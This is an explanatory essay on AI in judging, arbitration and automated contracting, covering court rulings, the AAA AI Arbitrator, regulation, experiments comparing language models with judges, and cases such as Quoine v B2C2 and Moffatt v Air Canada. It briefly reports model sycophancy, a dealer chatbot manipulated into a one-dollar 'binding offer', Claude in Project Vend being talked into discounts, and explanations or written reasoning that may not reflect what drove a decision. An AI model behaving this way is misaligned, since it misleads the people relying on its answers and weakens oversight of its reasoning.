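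The decision therefore does not settle whether a ruling made entirely by AI is valid. Immunity lets judges decide cases without fear of being sued by the losers, and it covers even rulings that an appeal court would overturn at once. Navarro treated the ruling as a judicial act because of the kind of act it was and the case it belonged to, and did not consider how the judge had reached it, though an appeal court might well do so.

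A similar question arose for arbitration in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. John LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam video game store, and asked a federal court to set the award aside, partly because he believed the arbitrator had used AI to write it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the case was the first to ask a court whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI is outsourcing his role. The court decided the case on jurisdictional grounds and did not answer that question.

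### An arbitration procedure with an AI draft built in

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, offers a procedure in which the parties agree to an award written by software, which Jeanniot's parties had not done. Its AI Arbitrator became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. Both parties have to opt in, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). If either declines, the case goes to a human arbitrator.

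National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes how the system handles a case. Suppose a roofer claims a builder owes her $40,000, and both agree to use the system. The roofer uploads her exhibits and legal authorities, and the system generates descriptions of them that she can edit. The builder files his response, and further replies may follow. The system then produces a checklist of possible conflicts of interest for the parties to confirm. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, and either party may object to the appointment.

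After that, the system writes a summary of the whole case. The roofer and the builder check it and comment on any errors, such as a wrong date for when the roofer finished the roof. The arbitrator reads the summary with their comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. The system then analyses the dispute and drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the result, revises them if necessary, and signs the award. The award is hers, and Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) confirms that she is responsible for it.

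The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers. Its drafts should therefore resemble what AAA arbitrators usually write, including any common mistakes.

In early tests, the AAA found savings of about 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the AAA also projects that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a time saving of 40% to 50%, about twice what the tests found. Real cases could show which figure is closer, but the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The consent rule may be one reason, because a builder who owes money has little interest in a faster award once a dispute has started.

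The American Arbitration Association (AAA) planned to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later in 2026, though it considers cases with live witnesses or complicated facts unsuitable for now. In March the AAA (2026) also announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same system to show one party how an arbitrator might decide its case. The simulator's output is not binding, which may make it useful, because a roofer who learns that she would probably lose can settle without raising the question of who decided the case.

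Sheehan set aside Jeanniot's award because Jeanniot had departed from the procedure that the parties were entitled to expect. By that reasoning, drafting by software would not by itself be a reason to set aside an AI Arbitrator award, because the roofer and the builder agreed to it. They could still complain if their arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, since they had also agreed to her review.

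But their agreement doesn't address Sheehan's point about reasons. The arbitrator receives a finished argument for one outcome, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that she will sometimes accept a bad argument. The AAA's procedure reduces this risk by having the parties correct the summary first. They know the facts better than the arbitrator does and have a strong incentive to find errors. But they don't see the draft award, so they can't catch a mistake in its legal analysis until the award has been issued.

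### Rules for judges

Legislators and judicial councils have mostly tried to leave decisions to judges and allow software for other work. Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which Domani quotes, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Judges may use AI for supporting work. The *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), issued by the CSM, the council that governs Italy's judges, acknowledge that anyone, including a judge, can already use public AI tools while the Ministry of Justice prepares its own.

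The Italian law clearly rules out a judgment that software issues by itself. It is less clear whether it rules out the Oristano paragraph. Drafting reasons could count as supporting work, or it could be part of what Article 15 reserves for the judge, because reasons explain how the judge interpreted the law and assessed the evidence. The Supreme Court may now have to decide between these readings. Similarly, the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which Sheehan quoted, say that no judge may delegate decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program, however capable it is.

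The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Similar systems are also high-risk if they are intended for arbitration or other forms of dispute resolution whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. High-risk systems are allowed, but their makers must manage the risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A recital to the Act states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity.

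The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that only improve the result of work a human has already completed. A tool that edits the wording of a judge's finished draft may therefore be exempt, but one that proposes an outcome is not. The Cagliari court drew a similar distinction, and both have the same weakness, because one chatbot can do both tasks. The classification also depends on the purpose the system's maker intended, so it suits a program sold to courts better than a general chatbot that a judge happens to use.

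None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. Until then, judges in the EU rely mainly on national law and guidance from their own councils.

In India, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy in July 2025 for the lower courts it supervises, and the Supreme Court of India drafted its own rules in 2026. The Kerala policy forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or judgments. It also requires courts to record each use of an AI tool, which could fill the gap in evidence that the Cagliari case exposed. An appeal court could then check whether the judge had used a chatbot to edit a paragraph or to choose the winning side. But this depends on judges keeping the record honestly, and those who delegate most have the strongest reason to leave something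 out.

### Conviction without a judge

The United Kingdom's Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 creates an automatic online criminal conviction, made without a judge, for minor offences in England and Wales. It covers only offences that can't lead to prison and that ministers have listed in regulations. The government said it would start with the offences of travelling on a train or tram without a ticket and fishing without a licence.

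A passenger without a ticket, for example, would receive a charge and an offer to deal with it online. If she accepted, she would plead guilty on a website, see the fixed penalty, and agree to it and the conviction. The system would then convict and fine her without a magistrate looking at the case. If she pleaded not guilty, or wanted to explain why she should pay less, the case would go to a magistrates' court. That court could also set aside an automatic conviction if it seemed unjust.

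The procedure doesn't need AI, because the program only has to check that the offence is on the list and that the accused has pleaded guilty and agreed to the procedure. The law fixes everything that follows. The procedure also avoids the problem with the speeding fine, where no person held the belief that the driver was speeding. Here the factual part of the verdict comes from the accused, who presumably knows whether she had a ticket.

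However, a guilty plea can be false. A passenger whose phone ran out of battery with a valid ticket on it might plead guilty because paying is easier than arguing, or because she doesn't know she may have a defence. A magistrate who read her explanation might notice this, but the program would never collect one. Her consent is also weaker than the roofer's and the builder's. They chose a procedure before anyone had decided their case, while she would be agreeing to her own conviction, probably without a lawyer.

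Nobody seems to have been convicted this way yet. Ministers have to list the offences and set the fines before the courts can use the procedure, and they had apparently not done so by early 2025, almost three years after Parliament passed the Act.

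## Experiments on AI judging and on public acceptance of it

The automatic online conviction works because the passenger admits everything that matters and the law fixes the rest. In most court cases, the parties disagree and someone has to weigh their arguments. Researchers have given language models cases of this kind and compared the models' decisions with human judges'. Other researchers have asked the public what they would think of a ruling made with AI. The two kinds of experiment need separate treatment because public trust in a system may not reflect how well it decides cases.

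### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Participants read the facts, the legal arguments and a summary of the lower court's ruling, then affirmed or reversed it. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the ruling either agreed with precedent or departed from it. A judge who cared only about the law would treat both defendants alike and change the result when the precedent changed.

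Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the earlier research resembled the model. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90% of cases and the students in 85%. The result for the judges is less certain because the 31 judges were divided among four versions, with only about eight for each.

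Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

They don't conclude that the model was the better judge. They think human judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome is a strength, though it looks like a weakness. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must also think professionals judge better than GPT-4o.

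That argument depends on the assumption that experience improves everything judges do. Experience probably makes them better at running a trial or knowing when to doubt a witness, but this experiment tested neither skill. If a legal question has the same answer for a likeable defendant and an unlikeable one, a judge who answers it differently for each has made a mistake, however experienced she is.

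Judges can also respond to a bad rule without ignoring it. In a conversation with Rapoport, a law professor, the US bankruptcy judge Norton says that she will follow the law even when it forces her to create a bad precedent. But she may announce the ruling in court instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result. She also urges the higher court to reconsider and warns lawyers in advance that they might do better to settle. An experiment that records only "affirm" or "reverse" does not capture these responses.

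### A car accident under a rule and a standard

For their next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the experiment, two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and a court in a third state must decide which state's law applies. If the court is in Wyoming, it follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. If it is in South Dakota, it follows an open-ended standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. They varied the court's state, where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

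GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and older models scored between 50% and 92%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this test can't measure any improvement over them because they made no mistakes.

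Sympathy had no significant effect on the decisions of GPT-5 or the judges. The effect found in the war-crimes appeal did not recur, which weakens the explanation that judges depart from the law out of concern for the parties.

"Correct" means that the answer matched Klerman and Spamann's reading of each state's law. South Dakota uses a standard, so a judge who chose the law of the accident state may simply have weighed the connections differently. Wyoming's rule allows no such latitude, and Klerman and Spamann's reading of it is hard to dispute, but judges made mistakes there too. Judges followed the law somewhat more often in Wyoming, though the difference was not statistically significant.

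Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret because, as *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, the experiment changed the content of the law along with its form. Suppose a judge always applies the law of the place where an accident happened, whatever her own state's law says. She would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota, so it would look as if Wyoming's rule constrained her more than South Dakota's standard did.

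University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that models follow the law so strictly because they learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions. Judges write in those opinions that the law required the result, and they may leave out other reasons for their decision. A model that learns from the opinions would then imitate judges as they present themselves.

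GPT-5's perfect score doesn't entitle it to decide a real accident case, because it doesn't hold the office of judge. A law student with a perfect exam score isn't entitled to decide one either, for the same reason.

### Cases on which good judges disagree

Appeal courts often face questions that have no agreed answer. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew 500 such questions from real cases and asked each model every question several times. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 still sometimes named different winners when asked the same question again. Those models are now old, but later researchers have used the same kind of question to test more than whether a model repeats its answer.

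Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 cases in which the appeal judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Models in 20 set-ups then acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side and named the winner. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the result depended on which model had written the arguments. They did not score any answer as correct, because experts had disagreed about these cases.

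They assigned advocates to the two sides at random, so two advocates should each win about half of their contests if the quality of argument makes no difference. For a pair of advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, the judge's persuadability is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

*p* is how far the stronger advocate's success rate lies above 50%, so if one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, *p* is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

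A judge should be somewhat open to persuasion, because hearing the parties is pointless if nothing they say can change the result. But the order in which a judge reads the two arguments should not matter. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in the contests between the strongest and weakest advocates, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them. A judge who tossed a coin each time would change the winner in about half.

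They also tried giving the judges an argument from only one side. Each model first decided the case without any arguments, and then saw an argument for the opposite result. In one version it saw the case afresh, and in the other the conversation included its own earlier answer. Four of the set-ups show how differently the models behaved:

| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate won | Winner changed when order was reversed | Changed its answer after one opposing argument, seen afresh | Changed its answer when also shown its earlier one |
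|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger reasoning budget) | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (reasoning) | 70% | 27% | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

In the first column, GPT-5-nano looks about as independent as the two large models. The other columns suggest that it couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one. It was swayed by almost any single argument, and when it read two it chose more or less at random. A court that tested a system only by checking whether better advocates won too often could mistake this randomness for good judgment.

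Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hard to persuade when it saw the opposing argument before it had given an answer, but it gave up its own earlier answer more than half the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They think a contest between two advocates largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. A judge who consults a chatbot alone and objects to its first answer doesn't have that protection.

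Suttle and Lillis mostly used models from 2025, so the percentages don't describe the best current systems. Wills cites research in which the order of the evidence also influenced legal professionals, including judges, when they assessed criminal cases. No one has tried Suttle and Lillis's reversal on the appeal judges who split over these 15 cases, so it isn't clear whether those judges would have done better than 11%.

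Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. This matters to judges who use chatbots to find the ordinary meaning of a word, as a US appeal judge did when he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on questions of ordinary meaning, varying the phrasing while keeping the literal content as constant as possible. The paper found the answers unstable, and argues that stability alone would not be enough. A model that always gives the same answer to a question is still a poor guide to ordinary meaning if a fifth of its answers are wrong and there is no reliable sign of which ones.

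Two models can also each be highly consistent and still disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and he can fully compensate the other party. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time. The models were advising a party, not judging a case, but a court that bought one of these systems might unknowingly be choosing a view of contract law.

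### Sentencing, bias and reasonableness

Legislators usually give judges a range of possible sentences, so researchers have to invent a benchmark to score a model's sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models with the average sentence that a group of judges gave. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that the models must be closer than the judges to any plausible one.

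A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves typically are, yet further from the right sentence. Suppose three judges give sentences of two, four and six years. Their average is four years, and they miss it by an average of one year and four months. A model that gives five years misses it by only one year. But if two years was the right sentence, the judges were wrong by two years on average and the model by three. Being close to the average does show that a model would make sentences more uniform. This would help a defendant who might otherwise have been given the harshest judge, but it would also preserve any severity that the judges share.

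Tests for bias have had mixed results. Liu (2026) gave five models short case descriptions that differed in one detail, such as a person's occupation, employer or credentials. Prestige influenced them less than it had influenced people in earlier research. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim effect", the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has suffered a wrong. GPT-4o's indifference to one sympathetic defendant therefore doesn't show that models generally ignore irrelevant facts.

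*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulated jurors rather than judges, giving each one a personal profile and an emotional statement from the defendant. The simulated jurors kept their early impressions, and their decisions reflected ideology and personal affinity. A statement could hurt the defendant as well as help. Some of this is expected from a model told to play a person with particular views, and the jurors never deliberated together. The study is more relevant to using models to rehearse a trial than to using them to decide one.

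Other legal standards refer directly to what ordinary people think. Whether a driver was negligent, for example, depends on what a reasonable person would have done. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) compared models' judgments of reasonableness with people's and found that some models reproduced the patterns in the human answers. The public's view is a fairly natural benchmark here, since the standard exists partly to bring that view into court. But a model that predicts the public's view well may also predict popular prejudices, which a judge is supposed to disregard.

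### Whether people would accept the result

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran the best-known early experiments on acceptance, published in 2022 as *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Participants read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or made its decision interpretable, and an AI proceeding with both features could seem about as fair as a human one with neither.

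Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that the gap had more to do with whether people thought the judge would be accurate and thorough than with a feeling of not being listened to, which is what Avery's woman in the small-claims court described. If so, the gap could narrow as people come to believe that AI systems are accurate, whether or not they are. The participants answered before ChatGPT existed, so their ratings are poor evidence of what people think now.

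Some people still expect AI to make rulings less fair. In March 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court began a pilot in which software summarises filings and drafts tentative rulings for civil judges. Kolmogorov Law's *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI* (2026) reports a poll of 400 Californians the following month. Asked how rulings made with AI assistance would compare with rulings by a judge and human staff, 46% said they would be less fair, 17% equally fair and 13% fairer, while the rest were unsure. To summarise a business dispute accurately, 59% would trust a human law clerk and only 11% would trust the software. A law firm commissioned this small online poll and announced it in a press release, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the 48-point difference in trust is far larger than the poll's margin of error of about five points.

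In the same poll, 91% of respondents wanted courts to tell the parties when AI had helped prepare a ruling. Disclosure could reduce trust at first, since 73% didn't know that California courts used AI. But people who find out later may be angrier than people who knew from the start, and a poll can't measure that if respondents learn of the practice only a minute before giving their opinion.

Explanations seem to make people more willing to accept unfavourable court rulings made with the help of AI. Researchers at University College Dublin studied people's trust in such rulings. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the study, says that participants trusted the ruling significantly more, and were less inclined to appeal, when they received an explanation of how the AI reached decisions. The study tested AI assistance, so it doesn't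 establish that people would accept a ruling without a human judge. The researchers also measured whether people wanted to appeal but didn't vary their right to do so, which leaves open whether a guaranteed appeal to a human would make the first ruling more acceptable.

Posner warned in his lecture that an explanation may not reflect what led to the decision. Such an explanation can still raise trust. If a misleading explanation makes people less likely to appeal, some will give up cases they would have won, though a court that wanted only to reduce its backlog might count the drop in appeals as a success.

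None of these studies followed people who had lost a real case. A participant who reads about a rejected claim doesn't have to pay the other side's costs or lose a house. People who do may care less about who decided and more about the result, or they may contest the decision because an AI made it. Researchers can't settle this with more vignette studies.

Real courts provide some evidence, but only about AI that assists judges. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and six lectures on how to use it and check its answers. A second group received the assistant and a general seminar, and a control group received only the seminar. The assistant had little effect without the specific training. Districts with a moderate share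 of trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year (6.3%), and the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly.

Those appeals came from people with a real stake in the outcome, so they are better evidence of how losing parties behave than people's ratings of imagined cases. But human judges made the decisions, and litigants who didn't know that software helped can't have accepted its help. Some may also have wanted to appeal but couldn't afford to. To find out whether people accept an AI judge, a court would have to tell the losing party that a machine had decided the case and make it cheap to appeal to a human.

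## Contracts formed by software agents

Companies have let programs make contracts with each other for decades, and courts enforce those contracts even when the programs' owners learn of a deal only afterwards. A court judgment can bind people who never agreed to it, but a contract is supposed to bind people because they agreed to it, so it is less obvious how programs can bind their owners this way. They can because contract law requires the parties to know less than people tend to assume.

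### Offer and acceptance

A contract normally arises when one party makes an offer and another accepts it. If a coffee roaster offers a café owner 20 kilos of coffee for $400 and she replies "yes", he must deliver it and she must pay. Her reply works much like a declaration, because it gives each of them a new legal right.

Courts use an objective test for whether someone has made an offer. They ask what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood from the other side's words and conduct, whatever the other side privately meant. If the roaster typed $400 but meant $430, he has still offered the coffee for $400. Scotland's new contract statute adopts the same test. Emma Wills explains in *Scotland's new Contract Act* that an offer exists if a reasonable recipient would understand that the other party intends to be bound on acceptance. Austin similarly held the cheat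 to his bet because other people can rely only on what they see and hear.

The test protects people who rely on appearances, so it doesn't help someone who knows that the appearance is wrong. But the other party's mistake must be about the terms of the deal, not just the circumstances. English judges drew this distinction in 1871, in a case that the Singapore Court of Appeal discusses in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). A farmer sold oats to a racehorse trainer, who refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The judges held that the sale would bind the trainer even if the farmer knew that the trainer wrongly believed the oats were old, but not if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

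The objective test does not require a party to know about the particular contract. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that a customer accepts by putting money in. The contract can therefore form without the owner knowing about it at the time. In 2007 an English court applied similar reasoning to insurers whose software calculated quotes and issued policies. The insurers had set the conditions in advance, so each policy bound them even before they knew of it.

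### Electronic agents in American law

Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. The term is misleading because an agent in law is ordinarily a person who acts for someone else, while the act treats the program as a tool.

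Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal, such as pressing a "buy" button. Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces in *Automated transaction*, adds that ordinary law determines the terms. Section 14 therefore defeats the objection that nobody knew about the deal, but not every exchange of messages is a contract. If the café's program offers $400 and the roaster's program answers $450, there is no contract yet because neither has accepted the other's price.

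The drafters' official comments explain that the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters assumed that electronic agents would only follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that AI might one day let these agents act autonomously. They left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

The statute also covers mistakes people make when dealing with machines. Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10 when ordering light bulbs from a website. Under section 10, she can escape the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the seller promptly once she learns of the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the bulbs, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can avoid the risk by adding a page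 that asks her to confirm the order.

Section 10 is much less useful to someone who shops through an AI agent, because it covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with the other side's program. If her own agent orders 100 items when she asked for 10, she has made no such error and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2024), dealt with AI more directly in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic systems, such as most language models in ordinary use.

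Under Article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. It can still refuse for other reasons, such as fraud or a breach of consumer law. Article 7 determines whose act the output was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the output is treated as the act of the person who uses the system to produce such output, even if she didn't expect it. The official guide, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text, lists facts that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A café owner who orders through a software company's agent is therefore normally the buyer, though she didn't build the agent and doesn't run it.

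The guide states that automated systems are tools with no will of their own. The drafters even avoided calling a system's output a "decision", and Article 5 refers to an "action" instead. Pintarich lost his waiver because the judges thought the word "decision" implied a mental process. A court can find that there was an action without looking for a mental process.

Under Article 8, an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an output if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the café has never bought more than 30 kilos in one order, and its agent orders 2,000. The café owner could hardly have expected this, and the roaster should have guessed that something was wrong, so he can't hold her to the order. If the agent orders 40 kilos, he has no reason to be suspicious, and the contract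 stands even if the order surprises her. The parties can agree on a different rule.

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law yet. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of which countries have enacted its model laws, dated 1 September 2026, has no column for this one, and the latest text it covers is from 2022. That is weak evidence, since a country could have acted before UNCITRAL added a column. The Parliament of Mauritius' *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems", but this wording comes from an older UN convention, from 2005. A Commonwealth model law is meant to make UNCITRAL's newer texts easier to adopt, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Enactment may take time. Slaw reports that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's first model law on electronic commerce, from 1996.

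### Trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it, using a program that collected prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new offers for Ether and Bitcoin, so over the next six days the exchange ran short of offers to trade them.

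B2C2, a trading firm, used software designed by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software normally calculated its prices from the best orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, though the market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. Boonen had included the fallback so that the software would always have a price and B2C2 would be protected if a trade went through in extreme conditions.

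On 19 April the shortage of orders led the exchange's software to treat two customers who had borrowed Ether as unable to repay it. The software bought Ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, but it cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

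Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected Quoine's main defence, which was mistake. They held that each contract arose when one program accepted the other's offer, even though no person knew about it. The customers had wrongly believed that they were buying at about the market price. The majority thought they believed this because they had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly. In the majority's view, that was not a mistake about the terms of the contract, and neither was the trainer's belief about the age of the oats.

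The majority also considered whether Quoine would have won if the mistake had been of the right kind. Quoine would still have had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he set the fallback price that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They would also have counted anything he or the people running the software learned before the trades. But Boonen had thought such trades unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might happen. The trial judge found that he had been opportunistic but not sinister.

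Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that the mistake was not strictly about the terms, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades under equity, a more flexible body of rules. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if told what was happening. Boonen had suggested the answer when he emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", objected that the majority's test required a programmer to foresee, perhaps months in advance, that every trade at a certain price would be a mistake.

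The majority thought that people who choose to trade through algorithms without keeping a right to review the deals can't ask a court to review them afterwards. Traders do need to know that a completed trade will stand, since they may already have used the proceeds in the next one. Mance's solution allowed for this, because a court could refuse to undo a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the Bitcoin.

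Quoine could also have protected itself with a clear cancellation rule. It had posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make the warning part of the contract. Mance replied that parties could also write their own terms about duress or misrepresentation, but that the law still protects them when they don't.

Mance seems right about these trades, because the price was absurd, B2C2 realised at once that something had broken, and nobody had yet relied on the result. The majority's worry about certainty is more convincing when a price is only 30% off, because reasonable traders could then disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

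Article 8 of the Model Law resembles Mance's approach, but it might not have changed the result. The customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price. Nobody at B2C2 was watching that night, and Boonen recognised the problem in the morning, so whether B2C2 should have known this depends on when its knowledge is judged. Under the guide, courts should judge the user's expectations at the time the system acts, but the guide gives no time for judging the other party's knowledge. A court might also read Quoine's irreversibility clause as an agreement to a different rule.

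### When nobody wrote the terms

The majority's test depends on the software being deterministic. B2C2's program could quote only the prices its rules produced, so Boonen's reasons for writing the rules explained the price. The trial judge had said that the law would have to develop for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose the roaster and the café owner both negotiate through language models. The roaster's model misreads a price list and offers 20 kilos for $40, and the café's model accepts at once. A person at the keyboard would have suspected an error, but here it is hard to identify anyone who knew of one. The company that trained the café's model did not know it would buy coffee, and the café owner had only told it to get a good price. Under the majority's test, she would probably be entitled to the coffee at $40. The lawyers Low and Mik had warned, in a comment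 on the trial judgment, that people who contract through algorithms could escape the law of mistake altogether if courts looked only for knowledge at the moment of contracting. Looking at the programmer's knowledge prevented this for Boonen's software, but it does not for a language model.

A court could look at the café owner's instructions instead, though few users will write anything as incriminating as telling a model to search for pricing errors and accept before the seller notices. If the owner had done so, she would have planned to exploit a mistake, even without knowing which one.

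A court could also treat what the model recorded as something its user knew. A company often counts as knowing what its employees learn at work, so if the café's model wrote "probably a typo" before accepting, the court could hold the café to that knowledge. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its output, and a developer could train a model not to write such things down. The Model Law's drafters considered a rule on the state of mind behind an automated action but left it out, so judges will have to work out which facts matter.

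Under Mance's test, the court asks only what a reasonable coffee buyer would have thought of the offer, so it doesn't have to look for a mind. This makes it the better test for language models, though it covers only obvious errors. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Staff persuaded it to give discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Customers who get a discount have little reason to suspect a mistake, since human shopkeepers give discounts too. Sales like these would bind the shop under either test, and they probably should.

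Some cases don't need a special test. In December 2023 a man told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He had dictated the words himself, so he could not reasonably have believed the dealer was offering him the car.

### A chatbot that described a policy wrongly

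A chatbot can cost its owner money without making an offer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused to refund the difference.

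In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal also held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another.

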